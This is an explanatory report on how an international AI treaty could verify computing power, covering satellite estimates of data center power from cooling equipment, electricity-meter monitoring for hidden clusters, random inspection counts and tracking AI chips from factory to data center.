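Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at the institute, told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team concentrates on cooling because it is a useful clue to power, and power is a guide to both computing capacity and cost. The team used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

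IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computing equipment uses. The overhead is a little more than 1 because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their total cooling capacity is 210.5 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI's model. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 MW of cooling by a standard conversion. Allowing for overhead, the building could support roughly 175 to 210 MW of computing equipment, or around 160,000 H100s if each uses about 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power.

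The match is not always so close. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate, depending on how the owner runs the fans. Where the researchers had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model using some of the same data. They expect 80% of IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

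Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When the institute applied its cooling tower model to a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the units were actually air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. The institute expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. Where it can, the institute compares several kinds of evidence. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of total power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the institute settled on 147.

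To estimate a site's computing capacity from its power, the researchers must know or guess the type of chip. They usually infer it from data on which chips the owner was buying at the time. The table shows the four largest sites by power for which Epoch AI gave both figures in late 2026.

| Site | Owner | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 790 |
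| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e | 1,210 |

New Carlisle uses the most power but ranks third in computing capacity, because its chips do less work per watt. At 40% utilization, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month. (The institute defines an H100e by speed in an 8-bit format, whereas the MIRI draft uses a 16-bit one. The two definitions agree for H100s but can differ for other chips.)

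The difference between chips grows over time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole Omaha site at 237 MW and 199,000 H100e in September 2026, and projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100e in 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds while computing capacity more than quadrupled, so an analyst who counted fans but assumed the wrong generation of chips could misjudge the site's capacity by a factor of nearly three.

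### Heat, radar and what stays indoors

Ordinary satellite cameras record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. Thermal cameras record heat, which can show whether a finished building is running. The news outlet Amenaza Roboto used the American satellite Landsat to detect heat from a 12 MW data center, according to its article published by the Pulitzer Center. Landsat's thermal sensor has a resolution of 100 meters, which standard processing can refine to 30 meters. At 30 meters, an analyst can distinguish a building from the street, but not one rooftop unit from another.

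In March 2026, the company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a much sharper thermal satellite with a resolution of 3.5 meters. SatVu, which sells thermal images, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that it can detect when a data center starts operating. The Federation of American Scientists also expects useful detail at that resolution but leaves the testing to future research.

Heat alone does not identify an AI data center, because cryptocurrency mines are also buildings full of hot chips. An earlier SatVu satellite photographed the heat from the largest such mine in the United States (Space.com, *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*). Seawater could also mask a data center's heat. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) calculate that a current of only 0.17 meters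 per second could keep a 200 MW cluster on the seabed from warming the surface by more than 0.3 °C, which is within the sea's natural variation.

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Teague and colleagues note that analysts already use radar and optical images to follow construction at shipyards and estimate how fast they build ships. Radar could also monitor a building site in a cloudy region, where optical images might be missing for weeks, but it cannot show what the finished building contains.

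None of these sensors can show which chips are inside a data center, who is renting them or what they are used for. The company using a data center may not own it, since AI companies rent much of their computing power under secret contracts.

### What the public catalog covers

In November 2025 the catalog contained 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100e, which Epoch AI described as roughly 15% of the world's AI computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten still used the 15% figure in July 2026. By December 3, 2026, the catalog had grown to 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, and Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

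Neither percentage measures how well satellites detect hidden sites. The team gives priority to large data centers that opened in 2024 or later, and most of them are in the United States, where local governments publish many permits. Much of the remaining computing power is in places the team has not yet studied. On the other hand, many of the sites it has found were already in the news, and a state looking for a rival's secret cluster would have fewer such clues. The average site in the catalog also has 157 MW of IT power, so the team's success is weak evidence of how well satellites can find clusters a tenth of that size.

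### Two companies and their claims

Satellites are better suited to checking a claim about a known site than to finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists tested this at a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the company building it, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before clearly shows the outline of the site and a strip of disturbed earth, which supports the claim. Two fenced construction yards were already there in May, but an analyst who came across them then would have had no reason to suspect a data center.

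On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its schedule was slipping too. It had first promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, and in April it moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

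The other case is Colossus, the first of two large data centers that Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. The study identified a third in the images, about as big as the 150 MW one, and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's announcement of another 150 MW. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

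Images of Colossus also exposed a violation. Officials had allowed xAI 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken in April 2025 from an airplane sent for the purpose showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. A foreign government could not rely on being allowed to send a plane, but it could probably have counted the turbines in satellite images too.

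The study presents its findings as an answer to Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy. They argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it was hard to determine the number of chips, their type or their power use from them. The differences in H100e per megawatt show that they were right about chip type, but they seem to have been too pessimistic about power, at least for sites with visible cooling. An estimate that is off by a factor of two or three can still be good enough for a treaty, because it can distinguish a building with 1,000 H100e from one with 100,000.

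### How small a site can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten consider progressively smaller sites, assuming that 10,000 H100e need about 10 MW and that nobody has tried to hide the building.

| Size | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else similar equipment appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | About 100 MW | Large cooling towers or chiller plants, about ten times as much as in the row below | Very few places; hard to conceal |
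| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, beside a building of about 2,000 m² | Cooling towers: 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets; 3% of US commercial buildings have central chillers |
| 100 H100e | About 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units beside a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

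Data centers become much harder to identify by their cooling equipment as they shrink from 10,000 to 1,000 H100e. Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, so a small building with a row of them stands out. A site of 1,000 H100e can use the same chillers as a hospital, and a site of 100 needs only equipment that a small office would have.

But size does not fully determine the type of cooling. The Abilene buildings use air-cooled chillers, despite being more than ten times larger than a 10 MW site. The owner of a 10 MW cluster could also use them to avoid cooling towers. An analyst would then have to notice that a small building had around ten chillers where one or two would be normal. Even a cluster with towers might need only one large fan, since each of the 5.5-meter fans at Omaha handles about 15 MW.

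The 10 MW detection floor comes from a single test. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies whether buildings in satellite images are data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Because the sample contained no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, the program's real floor could be anywhere in that range.

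Four misses are also weak evidence that small sites are invisible. A program that could find 40% of them would still miss four in a row about 13% of the time. A perfect score on the larger sites doesn't prove that the program is reliable, either. If there had been 20 larger sites, a program that misses one in seven would have had nearly a 5% chance of finding them all. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number comes from one study and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. They describe sites of 10,000 H100e as "mostly detectable". That is a fair reading of the equipment they analyze, but it is a stronger claim than Clymer's test can support.

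The detection floor also depends on heat rather than the number of chips, so it should be given in megawatts. At the ratio projected for Omaha in 2028, 10 MW of IT power would support almost 23,000 H100e, more than twice the 10,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten assume. If satellites get no better, the computing power of the largest cluster they might miss will grow as chips become more efficient.

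Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), expect that a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips. They estimate that such a cluster needs about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes, and doubt that a site that small would stand out. At 40% utilization, 5,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in six days and a run of 10^27 FLOP in 16 years.

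### Searching a whole country

Clymer's program and most of the published work with images concern recognition, or deciding whether a particular building is a data center. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a typical example, started with commercial lists of data centers, converted the addresses to map coordinates, matched these to building outlines, and checked aerial images to see whether each building was plausibly a data center. Even with addresses, this was difficult because some listings and images were out of date and some addresses led to a different building on the same campus.

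A treaty would also require searching places that nobody has listed. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even the largest data centers this way, because the buildings may look too generic, and it considers automated detection mostly conceptual so far. One set of images covering all of China would cost around $144 million at the cheapest commercial price in the study, about $15 per square kilometer. That is a lot for a research group but not for an intelligence service. Finding forbidden clusters would be harder than paying for the images, because the clusters would be extremely rare among ordinary buildings.

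A hypothetical country has a million small and medium-sized commercial buildings, ten of which hide forbidden clusters. Its buildings have the same kinds of cooling as American ones, and the search finds all ten clusters.

- **Clusters of 10,000 H100e:** About 3% of ordinary buildings have a cooling tower, which puts 30,000 on the list. Many of these towers are much too small for a 10 MW load. If sharp images let analysts dismiss 99% of the buildings, 300 false alarms remain, and about one building in 31 on the list is a real target.
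- **Clusters of 1,000 H100e:** About 3% of ordinary buildings have central chillers, which again gives 30,000. This time the equipment looks much the same on a hospital as on a data center, so analysts can dismiss few of them. Only about one building in 3,000 is a real target.
- **Clusters of 100 H100e:** About 43% of ordinary buildings have suitable air-conditioning units. The list has 430,000 buildings on it, and about one in 43,000 is a real target.

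For half of the flagged buildings to be real targets, the method could wrongly flag only about one ordinary building in 100,000. Researchers would have to test it on several hundred thousand buildings to confirm this accuracy. Clymer's result for sites above 10 MW is a detection rate, which doesn't measure false alarms.

Some false alarms would be real data centers that are not used for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Most of the industry's computing hardware in the early 2020s did not consist of AI chips. The United States also had 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. A treaty could shorten the list of suspected sites by requiring states to declare every large data center, whatever its purpose. Scher and Thiergart point out that this would include sensitive government sites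 that states might refuse to open.

Analysts can also use electricity records, chip deliveries or a tip from an employee to narrow the search before they look at any images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends satellite and infrared images, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Three hundred suspect buildings would be too many to inspect under most treaties, but an informant who named the right city might reduce the number to three.

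Government satellites are better than commercial ones, though the public does not know by how much. In August 2019 President Trump published an American intelligence photograph of a damaged launch pad in Iran, and outside analysts estimated its resolution at about 10 centimeters, roughly three times finer than the best commercial satellite images. Images that sharp would make it easier to count small fans and identify a model of chiller, but they would not show what is under a roof or whether an ordinary air-conditioning unit is cooling a data center or a supermarket. Governments keep secret how often their satellites photograph a given area, how well their thermal and radar sensors work, and whether they have software that searches for data centers. They may be able to find sites well below 10 MW, but no public evidence shows that they can.

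## Finding computing from its electricity use

A cluster too small for satellites to identify still needs electricity, and in most buildings a utility measures how much. Owners of AI chips want them running day and night, but most businesses use much more power when they are open than when they are closed. Utilities measure how steadily a customer uses power by its load factor, which is its average load divided by its peak load. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster that trains continuously has one close to 1.

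The largest sites are easy to spot on any grid. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) write in *From Barrier to Bridge* that one training campus can use as much power as a mid-sized city and that its demand can swing by hundreds of megawatts in seconds. It is less clear whether anyone could find the smallest clusters that a treaty might restrict. Parshall (2026) examines this for the United States in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, starting with a cluster of 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered.

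A server with eight H100s has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts (kW), and training jobs use up to about 80% of that. A cluster of two servers, with sixteen chips, therefore needs around 16 kW. Cooling adds 30–110%. Parshall assumes 60%, which brings the total to about 26 kW. An average American household uses 1.2 kW, so the cluster uses about as much power as 20 homes. Newer Nvidia servers with the same computing power would need about 18 kW, or 15 kW with liquid cooling.

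### From the meter to the substation

Electricity reaches a neighborhood through a distribution substation, which sends it out along medium-voltage lines called feeders. Each feeder has three wires, or phases, that share the load. Transformers near the customers then lower the voltage. The same 26 kW is a smaller share of the total load at each level further from the customer.

| Where the utility measures | Typical load or capacity | Share taken by 26 kW | Approximate meter error |
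|---|---|---|---|
| The cluster's own meter | 26 kW | All of it | Under 0.1 kW |
| Transformer on a pole, serving homes | 25–50 kW | Half to all | 0.1 kW |
| Transformer on the ground, serving larger buildings | Up to 3 MW | 1% or more | Up to 6 kW |
| One phase of a feeder | About 2 MW at peak | 1% at peak, 3–5% at the daytime minimum | 6–18 kW |
| Distribution substation | 10–100 MW | 0.03–0.3% | 20–200 kW |

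The feeder errors are Parshall's estimates for the protective equipment that utilities already have there. The other errors assume a meter accurate to 0.2%, a common grade for large customers. The cluster could overload the transformer on a residential street, but at a substation the meter's error could be several times larger than the cluster's entire load.

Analysts could still notice when a cluster switches on, because a meter that reads slightly high or low does so consistently. At the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02% of the load, 25 times better than their official accuracy. But other customers' equipment also causes jumps in the load when it switches on. At a Caltech meter carrying about 1 MW, ordinary equipment caused a jump of 30–53 kW roughly once a day, enough to hide a 26 kW cluster. The cluster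 would be easier to notice at night, but at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory it would not have stood out even then.

Utilities can remove much of this background with an energy balance, which subtracts all the customers' meter readings from the reading upstream. At Caltech this reduced the typical noise to about 4–5 kW, but unexplained jumps of 19–24 kW still occurred about once a day. The United States has around 200,000 feeders, so one false alarm a day on each would produce about six million false alarms a month.

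Power use during training also rises and falls with each step, as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging data. In the three jobs Parshall tested, this pattern repeated every 10 to 16 seconds. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses it to detect training inside declared sites. Parshall looked for it further upstream by adding the power use of recorded jobs to real recordings from the two campuses. When the cluster drew all its power from one phase, the detector found the pattern in almost every hour. When the cluster drew equally from all three phases, other loads mostly masked it. An operator could balance its load this way, or smooth the pattern with a small bank of capacitors. Most utilities also store readings only every 15 minutes or every hour, far too infrequently to show it.

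### A cluster with its own meter

The customer's meter is a much better place to look. About 85% of American commercial meters are smart meters, which can record consumption often enough to calculate a load factor. Homes are easy to rule out because 26 kW is far above normal household use. According to a federal survey, only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, and few of those use power as steadily as an AI cluster would.

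Parshall checked this with meter readings from 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kW. Only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, a search for large, steady loads would flag about 7,000 buildings with no hidden computing. A government could visit that many in a year. But the sample is mostly university and public buildings, so it may understate how many businesses use power around the clock.

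Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic. They argue that a steady load of 100 kW would blend in with cold stores, telephone exchanges and other mid-size customers that operate continuously, and they say the United States has millions of these. The survey does not support a number that high, since fewer than a million commercial buildings average even 25 kW. Parshall's conclusion that such a cluster would be easy to flag is more convincing for a government with access to every meter.

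An operator could still defeat the simplest version of the test, because the load factor depends on the month's highest reading. Running a 26 kW heater for 15 minutes once a month would halve the load factor. Analysts would need to examine the whole pattern of use, including how much power the building draws at night. Running the chips only during business hours would look more natural, but the operator would need more than twice as many chips to finish on time.

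### What utilities have already found

Utilities have long searched for hidden loads of this size, usually cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines. The most successful has been BC Hydro, the public electricity company of British Columbia, Canada. In 2006 it estimated that cannabis growers were stealing 500 gigawatt-hours a year, and it later raised the estimate to 850. Parshall calculates from police records that each farm's lamps used 20–32 kW, so 850 gigawatt-hours a year implies 3,000 to 4,800 farms. Ventilation and cooling might have doubled or tripled each farm's power use, which would mean there were fewer farms.

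BC Hydro installed 1.93 million smart meters, analyzed their readings and compared them with measurements on its feeders. The feeder data showed which areas were using unpaid power, and crews then searched those areas for illegal connections, according to the Invermere Valley Echo, a local newspaper. The company's *Smart Metering program* reports that theft fell by more than 80%, against a target of 75%. These are the company's own figures. A politician had accused it of inventing the theft estimates to justify the program, but the company denied this.

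Most of the drop in theft seems to be due to the customer meters. Theft had been falling since 2012, and the company only began using feeder measurements to detect it in late 2014. An energy balance also reveals only electricity that nobody pays for. If the owner of a covert cluster pays the bill, the cluster's consumption appears in both the feeder and customer readings, so the two still match. A government would have to search for suspicious paying customers, which a utility has little reason to do on its own.

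The municipal utility in Sacramento, California, did search among paying customers. By 2023 it was reporting homes to the police if they used more than 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of 3.8 kW. A 16-chip cluster uses about seven times as much. But according to EFF, a digital rights group that sued to stop the program, sheriff's deputies came to the home of a man who had never grown cannabis and used extra power because of a spinal injury. One of the utility's analysts admitted to exceeding the limit. The utility had sent police more than 33,000 tips by the time a California court ended the program for violating a state law on the privacy of electricity data. Parshall notes that American businesses have weaker protection against searches than households, but a treaty would probably still need new domestic laws.

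China's experience with Bitcoin is less encouraging. When Beijing cracked down on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, it ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use, and the state grid company in Sichuan province identified 26 mining projects. Parshall cites research from the University of Cambridge that found almost no Bitcoin mining in China in August 2021, but 22% of the world total there in September. Local officials may not have searched very hard, but a government with firm control of its grid still failed to stop an activity that uses a great deal of power around the clock.

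### A cluster behind someone else's meter

A careful operator would put the chips inside a factory or hospital that already uses a lot of electricity. Parshall assumes a cluster could escape notice if the host's average load were at least five times the cluster's. For 16 chips, the host would need to average about 128 kW, and roughly 235,000 American sites do. A cluster of 2,048 H100s uses 3.3 MW, and fewer than a thousand sites are large enough to hide it.

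Hiding a very large run in one place would be harder still. Parshall calculates that training a model with 10^27 FLOP in two years would take about 20,000 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic, and 32 MW of power. Only around fifty industrial sites, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories, could hide that much. These sites generate about half of their own power, so the extra load might not appear on a utility's meter. But the owner would have to generate more electricity, sell less of it or make fewer goods, and each of these leaves records.

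The factor of five is an assumption, and Parshall's test of the simplest possible search suggests that it somewhat overstates what inspectors could find. The search flagged any meter whose monthly consumption rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. It missed 17–26% of the clusters hidden behind hosts one to five times their size, all of which the main estimate counts as found. It also flagged 17 of 804 meters that had no cluster behind them, a rate that would produce about 20,000 false alarms across a million accounts.

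### How many inspections it would take

If meter readings cannot reveal which host is hiding a cluster, inspectors can visit hosts at random. Suppose that *k* of *N* possible sites contain undeclared chips. One random inspection misses them all with probability 1 − *k*/*N*. The chance that *n* inspections find at least one is therefore about

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*

For a 95% chance of success, the second term must fall to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so taking logarithms gives *n* × *k*/*N* ≈ 3 when *k* is a small share of *N*. Inspectors need roughly 3*N*/*k* visits. The 3 becomes 2.3 for a 90% chance and 4.6 for a 99% chance.

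Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 131 sites with 16 chips each to finish within two years, if the sites exchanged updates over ordinary internet connections. Inspectors would need about 3 × 235,000 / 131 = 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year. Parshall's own figure is slightly lower because the inspectors never visit the same place twice. Avoiding repeat visits makes a bigger difference when *k*, the number of hidden clusters, is very small. With one hidden cluster, the formula gives three times as many visits as there are sites to search, but inspectors who never repeat a visit need to cover only 95% of the sites.

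The table gives Parshall's estimates of how many random inspections are needed each year for a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. The number of hidden clusters is in parentheses.

| Size of the run | 16 chips per site | 128 chips per site | 2,048 chips per site | Inspectors do not know the cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 24,112 (13) | 8,239 (2) | 329 (1) | 39,966 |
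| 10^26 FLOP | 2,649 (131) | 1,627 (18) | 329 (1) | 6,748 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 267 (1,313) | 181 (174) | 77 (12) | 804 |

Splitting a run into smaller clusters can make it easier to hide, but each additional cluster is another that inspectors might find, so larger runs are easier to catch. Parshall compares the burden of inspection with that of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces about 30,000 times a year. OSHA may no longer be able to manage that many, since its 2026 budget proposal planned only 24,929, according to the trade magazine ISHN. By contrast, Parshall reports that the Spanish power company Endesa made about 428,000 inspections for electricity fraud in 2024. Checking a meter is much quicker than searching a factory, but Endesa's total shows that a country could organize visits on this scale.

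The table stops at 10^25 FLOP. A run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 would need only one cluster of 16 H100s, working for two and a half years in 8-bit arithmetic. To have a 95% chance of finding the cluster in that time, inspectors would have to visit about 90,000 sites a year, three times as many as OSHA usually does.

These estimates also assume that inspectors always find a cluster when they visit the right site. If they succeeded only half the time, because the owner disguised the servers or moved them before the visit, they would need twice as many inspections for a run spread over many sites. Accounting for the clusters missed by the simple search of meter readings would double the number again, to about 10,600 a year for 131 clusters. That figure excludes visits to buildings that the search had wrongly flagged.

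Parshall chose two years because a longer run would not be worth starting, since a later one with better chips and methods would overtake it. This assumes that a treaty has slowed technical progress. At today's pace, the limit would be about four and a half months. But the shorter limit would not greatly change the number of inspections per year. An operator who wanted to finish in half the time would need twice as many sites, so inspectors would need half as many visits but have half the time to make them.

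Inspectors with a 95% chance of finding a cluster within two years may still find it late. If they work at a steady pace, they have a 78% chance of finding one in the first year. Finding one of the 131 clusters would prove that someone was cheating, but shutting it down would remove less than 1% of the project's computing power. Investigators would have to trace the other sites before they could stop the run.

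### What another country could learn

Parshall's study is mainly about private groups hiding clusters from the state. It shows what a government could find on its own territory if it trusted the electricity readings. If the state itself is hiding a cluster, it can tell its utility to alter the records, and a foreign intelligence service would not normally have those records anyway.

The study also leaves out clusters that generate their own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a fairly easy way to escape power monitoring at any scale. A 26 kW generator is small, and many building sites have one like it. A 30 MW cluster would need a power plant, which satellites might reveal, as they did with the gas turbines at Colossus.

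Without cooperation, outsiders can learn most about the largest sites, whose substations and generators appear in satellite images. Published market data can also help. Choi (2026) studied the training of three Google models using hourly emissions from American power plants, and used variations in electricity prices when parts of the grid were congested to work out which plants were closely connected to the data centers. A government that wanted to hide its computing could stop publishing such data.

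Rapid swings in power use are another clue. The US Department of Energy recommends combining two kinds of grid sensor to monitor the oscillations that data centers and other large loads cause. A foreign service would have to place its own sensors on the grid or gain access to the utility's. Hackers or an informant inside the utility could instead copy the customer records. A basic search needs only each meter's average and peak load for each month, but it would miss a secret cluster if the government had falsified that cluster's entry.

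A treaty would therefore have to give the other parties feeder readings as well as customer records, so that inspectors could check that the records were complete. Ideally, the feeder readings would come from the inspectors' own sealed meters. If a government deleted a customer, the remaining customer readings would no longer add up to the feeder reading. This would expose a large omission, but a small one could fall within the error in estimated line losses. In a British study that Parshall cites, that error was 0.4–1% of the electricity supplied when losses were estimated from half-hourly readings. On an average American feeder, that would be about 16 to 39 kW, and the missing cluster might use only 26 kW.

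The parties would also have to declare private generators and open ordinary businesses to inspection at short notice. Random searches for small clusters would require far more access than the inspections of suspect sites that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends. A search for 131 clusters would need more than 2,600 visits a year in a country the size of the United States, compared with ten warhead inspections a year under New START. Governments might accept so many visits only if their own officials carried them out and foreign inspectors joined a random sample. The electricity records alone would be sensitive, because a rival could use them to tell when each factory and military base was busy.

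## Counting chips from the factory onward

Searching a large country for small clusters could take thousands of inspections a year, because inspectors would not know which buildings to visit. Many proposals therefore start at the factory. Only a few firms can make AI chips, and a monitor who records each chip as it leaves the factory can later ask the chip's owner to show it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production and seven would keep a register of where chips are.

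In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart would have states both track chips and look for data centers, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable because developers are getting better at training one model across many data centers. A covert project might therefore not need any building that stands out, but it would always need chips.

### From the lithography machine to the data center

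Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips but rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture the processors. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC accounts for about 90% of the world's advanced chip production. Three other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply the processor with data quickly. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package, and server makers build the finished chips into computers.

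| Step | Main firms | What a monitor could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Machines delivered to each factory |
| Processors | TSMC | Wafers, and working processors cut from them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks delivered |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips, by serial number |
| Servers | Supermicro, Dell and others | Servers, and the chips in each |
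| Data centers | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and others | Chips installed, stored or scrapped |

Comparing counts from different production steps can reveal discrepancies. A standard wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100's, but some will be defective, so the number of wafers gives only an upper limit on the number of chips. Each H100 needs five working stacks of memory. If memory makers delivered five million stacks for H100s and the packaging plant reported 900,000 finished chips, half a million stacks would be unaccounted for, enough for another 100,000 chips.

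These counts would also give early warning. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before shipment. Installing the chips in a data center then takes weeks or months more.

Koopmanschap and Barten think states could already control new chips by tracking each one from the factory to a monitored data center, refusing transfers to anywhere else, and halting production at any plant that did not allow tracking. Nobody can currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. If simpler chips became good enough for a dangerous model, a secret factory would be easier to build, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it would still be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

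The argument for counting chips is convincing for the factories, but chips change hands several times after they leave. Governments would also have to agree on who does the monitoring. The most useful place to count is Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would depend on access to plants that neither controls.

### How many AI chips exist

Without access to factory records, analysts estimate the stock of AI chips mainly from company accounts. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI hardware, estimates how much came from each type of chip, and divides by estimated prices to get the number sold. For example, $10 billion in revenue at an estimated price of $25,000 gives 400,000 chips, but if the true price was $30,000, Nvidia sold only about 333,000.

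The resulting errors can be large. Epoch AI estimates 147,645 units of Nvidia's A100 chip for the first quarter of 2022, with a 90% range from 113,423 to 191,482, or from 23% below the estimate to 30% above it.

The institute then assigns chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a chip as belonging to the cloud company that provides it, even if an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic rents it. These counts do not show which country the chips are in.

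In January 2026, Epoch AI's first public count put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July, used a later figure of 20.2 million, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a particular company. They call these "chips", but the figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100e, apparently for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the computing power at that time.

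The other 4.5 million were split between Chinese companies as a group, with 1.12 million, and "other" owners, with 3.36 million. Many of those 3.36 million belong to smaller companies that an investigator could identify. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would still be unaccounted for after such a search.

The stock has grown quickly since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the whole stock grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. An estimate based on the satellite catalog is lower. The catalog's 15.1 gigawatts would support about 16 million H100e at the average density of its four largest sites. If that is 46% of the world's total, the total is about 35 million. Chips that companies have bought but not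 yet switched on may explain part of the difference.

Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so customs records help show where the chips go. Epoch AI used these records to estimate that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Many of the chips China received were slower models, so its share of the chips themselves was larger, about 18%, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

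### Small errors in a large stock

Suppose monitors can account for 99% of a stock of 20 million H100e. The missing 1% is 200,000 H100e, which could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about five months at 40% utilization. Accounting therefore has its own detection floor, which rises with the stock. If the stock grows to 50 million and the error stays at 1%, the missing 500,000 H100e could finish the same run in two months.

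The table shows how small the error must be for monitors to notice that a cluster is missing from the accounts.

| Missing cluster | Share of a stock of 20 million H100e | Share of a stock of 50 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 H100e | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 H100e | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| 16 H100e | 0.00008% | 0.00003% |

Estimates based on revenue cannot come close to this, because uncertainty about the price of a chip creates an error larger than even the largest cluster in the table.

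Shipping records could give a much more accurate count if their errors were random. If 20 million chips travel in 20,000 shipments of 1,000 each, and each record is typically off by 10 chips in either direction, most of the errors cancel out and the total is typically off by 10 × √20,000, or about 1,400 chips. But if someone removes 10 chips from every shipment, the errors add up to 200,000. A monitor who tests the records only for random errors will greatly underestimate how many chips a smuggler could take.

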